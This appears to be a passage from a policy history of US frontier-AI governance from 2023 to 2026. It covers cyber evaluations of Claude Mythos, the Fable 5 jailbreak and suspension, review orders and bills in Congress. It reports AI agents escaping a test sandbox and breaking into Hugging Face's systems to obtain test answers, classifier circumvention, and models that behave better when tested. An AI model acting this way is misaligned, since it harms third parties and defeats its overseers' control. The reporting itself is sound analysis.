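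People who accept an invitation to answer more than 70 questions about AI are probably more interested in its dangers than most officials are. More than half of the respondents listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause in training, helped fund the survey. The researchers describe their sample as unrepresentative, so the percentages should not be taken as the views of the whole national security workforce.

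The survey does show that a large majority of the experienced security professionals who responded thought the risks were real before the public learned of that July's agent intrusions, but they disagreed about how fast development should go. Asked to choose between faster development and more safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. A president who asked this group whether to slow companies down would have received no clear answer.

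### The case for waiting

Governments also had a good reason to wait that did not depend on China, which was that people had repeatedly been wrong about what language models would do. A law written after GPT-2 would probably have focused on fake news articles, and both the EU's first draft and the compute thresholds of 2023 were soon out of date. Legislators rarely fix outdated laws. The main American law on the privacy of stored email, written in 1986, still gives less protection to messages more than 180 days old because few people kept email that long at the time.

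Early rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, because a large developer can hire lawyers and testers more easily than a new competitor. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, but others were presumably useful.

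The harm from delaying an invention is easy to overlook because the people it would have helped never learn what they missed. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes. Delaying a language model could do similar harm, for instance to people who would have used it to find and fix software flaws.

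Finally, waiting had worked for a while. The models of 2023 did not cause a catastrophe, and the small studies of biological misuse then available found no clear increase in danger. A government that waited that year let people use helpful products and avoided writing a complicated law about models that companies replaced within months.

This is a strong argument against early licensing. It is weaker against rules such as California's, because their main duties apply only to the largest developers, while the privacy law applied to millions of businesses. It is weaker still for open-weight models, because a law passed after their release cannot recall them. Waiting is useful only if the government uses the time to learn. The administration silenced CAISI in 2026, which made it harder to know when to stop waiting.

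### Mallaby's case for political will

Mallaby thinks the solution was always fairly obvious. The government inspects aircraft and reviews the evidence for new medicines, so it could require an agency to examine frontier models and block dangerous ones. Training them takes huge clusters of chips that a regulator can see. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said the hard part had been finding the political will. He credited Biden's officials with acting early on chips but criticized them for settling for voluntary promises from American developers. When people reply that Congress would never have passed a law, he says that is the same lack of will.

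He makes the technical problem sound easier than it is. Some models can tell when they are being tested and could behave better during the test, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do. In 2023 the agency he wants would also have had to decide, with very little evidence, what counted as dangerous. Officials who lacked "political will" also had different reasons. Some sincerely believed that rules would help China or that the danger was exaggerated, and others had companies and donors urging them to do nothing.

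His view fits 2023 much less well than 2025 and 2026. By then, developers themselves were reporting that they could not rule out serious misuse, California had shown that a narrow reporting law was possible, and the administration was prepared to intervene in the chip market and in the release of particular models. Mallaby expects governments to agree eventually on limits for the most dangerous open-weight models, but he is less sure they will do so before something very bad happens.

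## April to August 2026: cyber capability and pre-release review

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities, even in open-source software that specialists had been checking for decades, and combine several of them into a complete attack. The Trump administration had left such dangers to the developers for more than a year. Eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed an order on government review of the strongest models before their release.

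OpenAI had also withheld a model, GPT-2, in 2019, and critics had accused it of seeking publicity. Skeptics said much the same about Anthropic, but this time a government institute had taken its own measurements of the company's model.

### The 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute first gave Mythos "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

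These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of actions across many machines. UK AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the testers estimated that a person would need 20 hours. They gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

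Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in a long attack, because one step that the model can't get past stops everything after it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have a success rate per step of

0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963, or about 96%.

Raising the success rate for each step to about 98.4% would double the share of completed attacks to 60%. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty.

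In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) quotes the institute's results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so some of the improvement may have been luck. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computers that control industrial equipment. No model had finished that simulation before.

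The institute also shortened its estimate of how long models' cyber abilities took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster estimate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

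The simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. They had no staff watching for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Many hospitals, small banks and local utilities have weakly defended networks.

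Skeptics also disputed Anthropic's claim to have built something uniquely dangerous. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe, which weakens the claim. But the test results were less comforting for governments, because they meant that a second company had reached a similar level within weeks and that one developer's restraint would not protect anyone for long.

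### Restricted access and the Treasury's role

Anthropic gave Mythos first to 12 American technology and financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure, in a program called Project Glasswing. It then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. The companies were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access for the same reason.

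Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attacks with such a model could threaten the financial system. In *Locked Down*, Leicht attributes Bessent's involvement to small banks' worries about cybersecurity. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) credits him with giving an early warning. Bessent worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to resume contact with Anthropic. Less than six weeks before the announcement, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic.

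Bessent's role helps explain why Mythos changed policy when earlier warnings had not. Warnings about biological weapons concerned a possible future harm, and officials could point to studies that found little effect. Mythos had already found flaws in software that banks used, and Bessent's job in the cabinet included protecting banks. Officials could also see why a bank would want its software fixed first without settling the dispute over human extinction or understanding how a model works.

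### How 90 days became 30

By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government a model up to 90 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that technology companies wanted 14 days. Trump was to sign the order on May 21 in front of the companies' leaders. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the leaders were already flying to Washington.

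Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and Politico, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had warned him by phone that reviews could slow development. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this and said the two men had spoken to Trump only after his decision. Sacks had left his White House job in March to help lead the president's council of science advisers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but he still had influence.

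The final version took less than two weeks. Some people involved wanted compulsory testing, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks obtained a voluntary process, a 30-day limit, and agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump decided on June 1 that enough companies would accept 30 days. He signed the order the next day. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the earlier draft "nearly identical" to the signed order.

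Thirty days therefore seems to have been a compromise between 90 and 14 days rather than an estimate of how long testing takes. A month is long enough to run existing tests, but evaluators who find an unfamiliar ability may have to build a new test and finish it within the same month.

### What the June 2 order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to create a process with four parts:

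1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They consult White House advisers and NIST.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count.
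3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the third part of the order, the 30 days come before the first release to partners, though news reports often described this part as a review in the month before public release. For a model like Mythos, which went to selected companies first, public release might come months later or never.

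The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Trump did not specify what happens if the tests go badly, how officials should choose among companies that all want early access, or how a developer can challenge a decision. The order does not name CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers.

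The section does not authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", under the terms of its last clause. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for this language. But the clause limits only that section, and a later clause preserves all agency powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

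### The new national security memorandum

On June 5, Trump replaced Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, from several suppliers at once. It gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff do not have to use older models than the public has.

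The most contested part requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly break this policy, but an agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

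Biden had made the civilian AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, the main contact for voluntary testing. Trump's memorandum gives neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department any role, and the commerce secretary is not among its recipients. It instead assigns the NSA, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standard testing methods and work with companies on protecting models from theft and distillation. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

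*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents different readings of the memorandum by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government can't build frontier models itself and so uses contracts and its own testing to get models it can trust. He thinks Congress should decide the limits on surveillance rather than leave them to a company or the president. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than Trump admits, especially in making commanders responsible for how they use AI. He doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was harsher, dismissing the passages on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing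 Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Nguyen's reading explains the memorandum better than the charge that Trump simply removed safeguards, because agencies still have to test what they buy. But they test whether a product works reliably for the government, and the public can't learn from those tests whether a company should release a model to everyone else.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

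Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

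On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Dario Amodei to tell him that export controls were coming. The letter imposing them arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back to say that Anthropic would have to take the models offline for everyone, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. So the rule on foreign users was a legal means of removing the models for everyone. The models were offline by 10 p.m.

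Anthropic thought the danger was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that older models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

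Besides the jailbreak, officials were angry about who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, to get the model, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked, but the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

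The administration and Anthropic also gave conflicting accounts of the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official claims that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. A person familiar with the administration's thinking says the company at first refused to treat the Amazon report as a real problem. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release the model, and a source close to the company says it did not refuse to fix anything. The formal process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not exist yet, and without a public record of the approval, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

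### The legal authority and the terms for lifting it

Commerce did not publish its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the letter's legal authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce had often used "is informed" letters against particular Chinese buyers of chips, but never for anything as broad as a ban on every foreign national. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide whether the letter was lawful.

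Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. It first argued that it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes were not good enough, according to a US official quoted by Axios. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more ordinary programming requests. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, although the government had just forced the model offline.

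On June 26 officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Less than a month after Trump had disclaimed any system of preclearance, Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

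The suspension showed that officials and developers needed a common way to judge jailbreaks, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others started drafting one. They proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. A government with such a scale in June might still have demanded a fix, but it would have had more trouble justifying a 90-minute deadline.

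### The framework of August 4

The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Three days later, administration officials presented the voluntary framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so the public knows only what participants have told journalists.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Developers submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies have up to 30 days to review it. The officials keep the model in a high-security environment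 and log who uses it.

During that time the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model. This restriction could matter more than the review itself, because companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and earlier laws and agreements mostly ignored that period. A month of limited access may also slow down a company that wants to use its best model to write software or do research, which would give it a reason not to volunteer.

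The thresholds, the tests and the list of trusted partners remain secret, so a company that hasn't been told the thresholds can't know whether its next model will cross one. Smaller companies complained that only a handful of firms had been included in discussions of a framework that could influence the whole market. Customers might also prefer models that seem to have government approval, which the largest developers would get first.

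The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some people thought this would help the developers of these models, since they would face no review. Others feared that banks and government contractors would avoid models that no official had examined. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The commercial complaint is plausible, but in August it was too early to see any effect on sales. The security gap is clearer, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were publishing models not far behind the best American ones, and a voluntary American process cannot cover them. Including American open-weight models would also have been difficult. Officials had accepted Fable because of its classifiers, and, as Leicht points out, anyone with a model's weights can remove such safeguards. Reviewers could ask the developer of an open-weight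 model to delay its release or train it differently, but better classifiers would not solve the problem.

### Improvisation and the security agencies

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the June order and memorandum as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but worries about how officials made that turn. He describes a pattern in which they overreach during a scare, retreat partway when people object, and keep some of the new control. Fable fits this pattern well, because Commerce lifted the ban but Lutnick kept the right to restore it. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first. OpenAI had already agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 from most customers.

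He also expects the NSA to become more powerful than the order's wording suggests. Once its officials see every important model first, they can delay one by asking for another test or answering a few days late, without formally blocking it. Classified information makes such delays harder to challenge, because the agency can say that only people with clearances understand the danger. On June 30, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, a comparison that supports keeping decisions within the intelligence agencies.

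Other critics disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but they all objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who was sponsoring a bill on the subject, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

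There is a serious defense of what officials did. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and nobody could expect it to pass one within weeks of Mythos. The administration had an agreed framework about four months after Mythos was announced, far less time than the EU took to put its duties into effect. Companies cooperated partly because the process was voluntary. The NSA was a reasonable choice to judge hacking ability because it knows how foreign states attack networks, and CAISI had few staff and little money.

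Some secrecy is also justified. If officials published the test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which techniques worked. A drawback of relying on the NSA's expertise is that the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own use for an unreleased model that finds unknown flaws. An outside check on how it uses that early access would be useful.

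The defense is convincing against the view that officials should have waited for Congress, but it is weaker support for the claim that they had no other choice. Biden's reporting rule had taken about three months to start, so officials could have introduced a new compulsory rule on a similar schedule. Acting quickly also did not require a 90-minute deadline for a flaw that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models shared. Axios wrote that the government had hastily used a blunt measure instead of a precise one.

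The administration also withheld the review procedure, which it could have published in August without revealing any test questions. A developer planning a launch needs to know who makes the decision, how long the decision can take, what recourse it has if it disagrees, and how the government chooses the companies that get a model early.

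## July to December 2026: AI agents' intrusions and the bills in Congress

The review process that officials presented on August 4 covered models that companies were about to release. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The intrusions

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and other AI software. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the stronger prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep programs away from real systems. Between July 11 and 13, the models got out of the sandbox and into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

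*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents were probably responsible. It reached that conclusion on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. A reporting law would not have shortened that delay, because California's law and the federal bills that followed count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident.

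Anthropic's agents also broke into outside organizations' systems, and the European Commission questioned both companies about such incidents in November. In a milder case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). This was not a break-in, since the form was public, but the tests had again reached a real organization. The public learned of the applications only in the autumn.

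### Why attention moved to the developers

Until July, officials had mostly worried about what other people would do with a model, and the safeguards were meant to address that. Classifiers blocked dangerous requests from users, developers guarded their weights against thieves, and the June order let officials examine a model before outsiders got it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own staff were running the test, and nobody misused a model.

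Officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of its cyber abilities. The delay could not prevent an intrusion that began inside the company, and a pre-release review would not have covered the prototype, which OpenAI had no plan to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access, though no law required this.

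People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Many politicians called the agents "rogue", which suggests they had aims of their own. Researchers thought this word might make the system sound too human, because it was working on a goal that people had set, according to an Associated Press report carried in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI said its test prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation".

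The researchers have a point. The incident is good evidence that a sandbox failed and that the models continued an assigned task when they should have stopped, but much weaker evidence that a model wanted anything. The difference matters for policy because engineers know a lot about building stronger sandboxes, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will respect a limit its developer forgot to enforce. Under either interpretation, the models intruded into Hugging Face's systems, and the developer was the one who could have prevented it.

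### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

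They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that the signers didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

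Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next faster. This becomes more dangerous if a model doesn't behave as its developers intended, because its successors could inherit the fault before anyone notices. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude was already writing most of the code the company added to its own software. Writing code is only part of AI research, so this does not show that a runaway process had begun.

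The signers turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. A coordinated slowdown needs someone to check that every company is taking part. It also needs China's participation, or at least a way to verify what Chinese developers are doing. Some experts compared this to nuclear arms control, which is optimistic because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data center is computing.

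The letter set no date or danger level at which a slowdown should start, and it did not commit its signatories to anything. A skeptic could argue that it also gave companies a reason to carry on, because it implied that nobody could slow down until governments had built the tools. Still, it was more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction, which had only called for treating the risk as a global priority. Governments could fund the missing verification methods.

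Amodei went further on September 12, saying the whole industry should slow down to give safety work time to catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. His company, Anthropic, was still training new models when he made this forecast. He offered outside evaluators continuing access inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same.

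Republican leaders were unmoved at first. On September 13 House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

### The accord of September 29

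Two weeks after that post, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed an accord with six of them:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems, according to AP. They also agreed to internal controls and a board committee to oversee them. The accord left room for later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company can dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law.

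The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, by giving someone the job of checking whether companies keep their word. The earlier commitments had no auditor, so Wang and colleagues later had to judge compliance from public documents. OpenAI and Meta accepted outside audits even though both had opposed SB 1047, which would have made such audits compulsory. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

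On the same day, Trump signed an executive order adopting the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence and told agencies to use it in official documents. Researchers normally use that term only for systems that surpass people at almost everything, so the change made it harder to tell whether an official was talking about current chatbots or future dangers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

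On October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, during Trump's first term.

The White House gave few details, but Hindustan Times describes a charter that journalists had seen. It names three vice chairs:

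- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. None of the people named is an AI researcher.

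The charter requires the group to examine risks to banks, energy, transportation, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. It must report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, within 120 days, or by around February 1, 2027. The Pentagon's committee on future AI must report one day earlier. The Force's report should cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

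The most important question in the charter is whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Trump's task force was considering a new reporting rule twenty months after he ended Biden's on his first day back in office.

Clayton seemed to favor it. On October 17 he said that a process for reporting incidents was a central priority, and he used the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reports. He also argued that an agent's independence does not excuse its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

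He wanted to model the Force's work on how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, and he expected to adapt their methods through dialogue with the companies. Unlike those agencies, the Force cannot punish firms that refuse to cooperate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wondered whether it would turn out to be a public-relations exercise.

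### Four bills

By then several bills would have given an agency that authority. The table compares the four main ones. It shows two versions of the FRONTIER Act because Trahan, one of its two sponsors, began rewriting it in the autumn.

| Bill | Who is covered | What it requires | Who decides | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers of "covered foundation models", under rules from the Commerce Department | Access for the NSA before release and after substantial changes; a review of 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The NSA | Release generally waits until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
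| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | A risk report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; safety frameworks and yearly audits for large developers | The Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's redraft | No change reported | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | No change reported | No change reported |
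| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer others a system whose training took over $100 million in computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | The ability to slow or stop the system; incident reports within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Participation in a federal testing program before release | The Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

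The sponsors were responding to different fears. Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler, wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. He said in November that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reported.

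Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wrote the Kill Switch Act for what Lieu's office called "AI that takes actions", rather than AI that answers questions. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a complete draft already existed on July 13, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, before any of the known intrusions. A year later, they used the intrusions to argue for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders.

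Each of the four bills gives the main job to a different part of the government, partly because each sponsor sees a different danger and partly because Congress divides AI among many committees. If Congress passed all four, a developer might have to report the same escaped agent to two departments under two deadlines, while a third department tested its next model.

Other members preferred to let victims sue. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Liability doesn't require a new testing agency, and a company that must pay for its agents' damage has a reason to build a stronger sandbox. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it works poorly when the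 damage is more than the company can pay.

The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One criterion in their definition of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorization. Models had arguably shown that ability already, so the ban might cover much more than its name suggests.

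### How officials could stop a model

Two of the bills would give the government an emergency power to stop a model, which it did in June with an export-control letter. The commerce secretary would have that power under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). He could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the bar for "catastrophic" where California's SB 53 does, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The process has two stages:

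1. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close, and then he must explain that in writing.
2. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. It needs written findings, and the public gets to read it, apart from secrets.

The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The secretary has to share the information he relied on, show that adequate evidence supports the order, and decide within 30 days. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days.

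Under these rules, officials could still have taken Fable 5 offline in one evening, but they would have had to write down their reasons, show Anthropic the evidence and defend the order at a hearing. They might well have lost, because if weaker models shared the flaw, as Anthropic claimed, it would be hard to call it an imminent threat to 50 lives. The bill also has a serious drawback for developers, because no court could block a provisional order before it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore bind a company for up to 45 days.

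The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other attempt. Officials might get around this limit by giving a different reason; the June letter, for instance, was formally about access by foreigners.

Lieu and Moran's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is simpler. Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop a system only after it determined that a "covered incident" had already happened. There are four kinds:

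- unintended behavior that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended

The last three can happen before anyone is hurt, so officials would not always have to wait for a disaster. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill puts no time limit on a shutdown order, which makes it a blunter power than the one in the FRONTIER Act. CISA would have to administer this power with a much reduced staff.

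Neither power would do much about open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies.

### A model that has earned nothing

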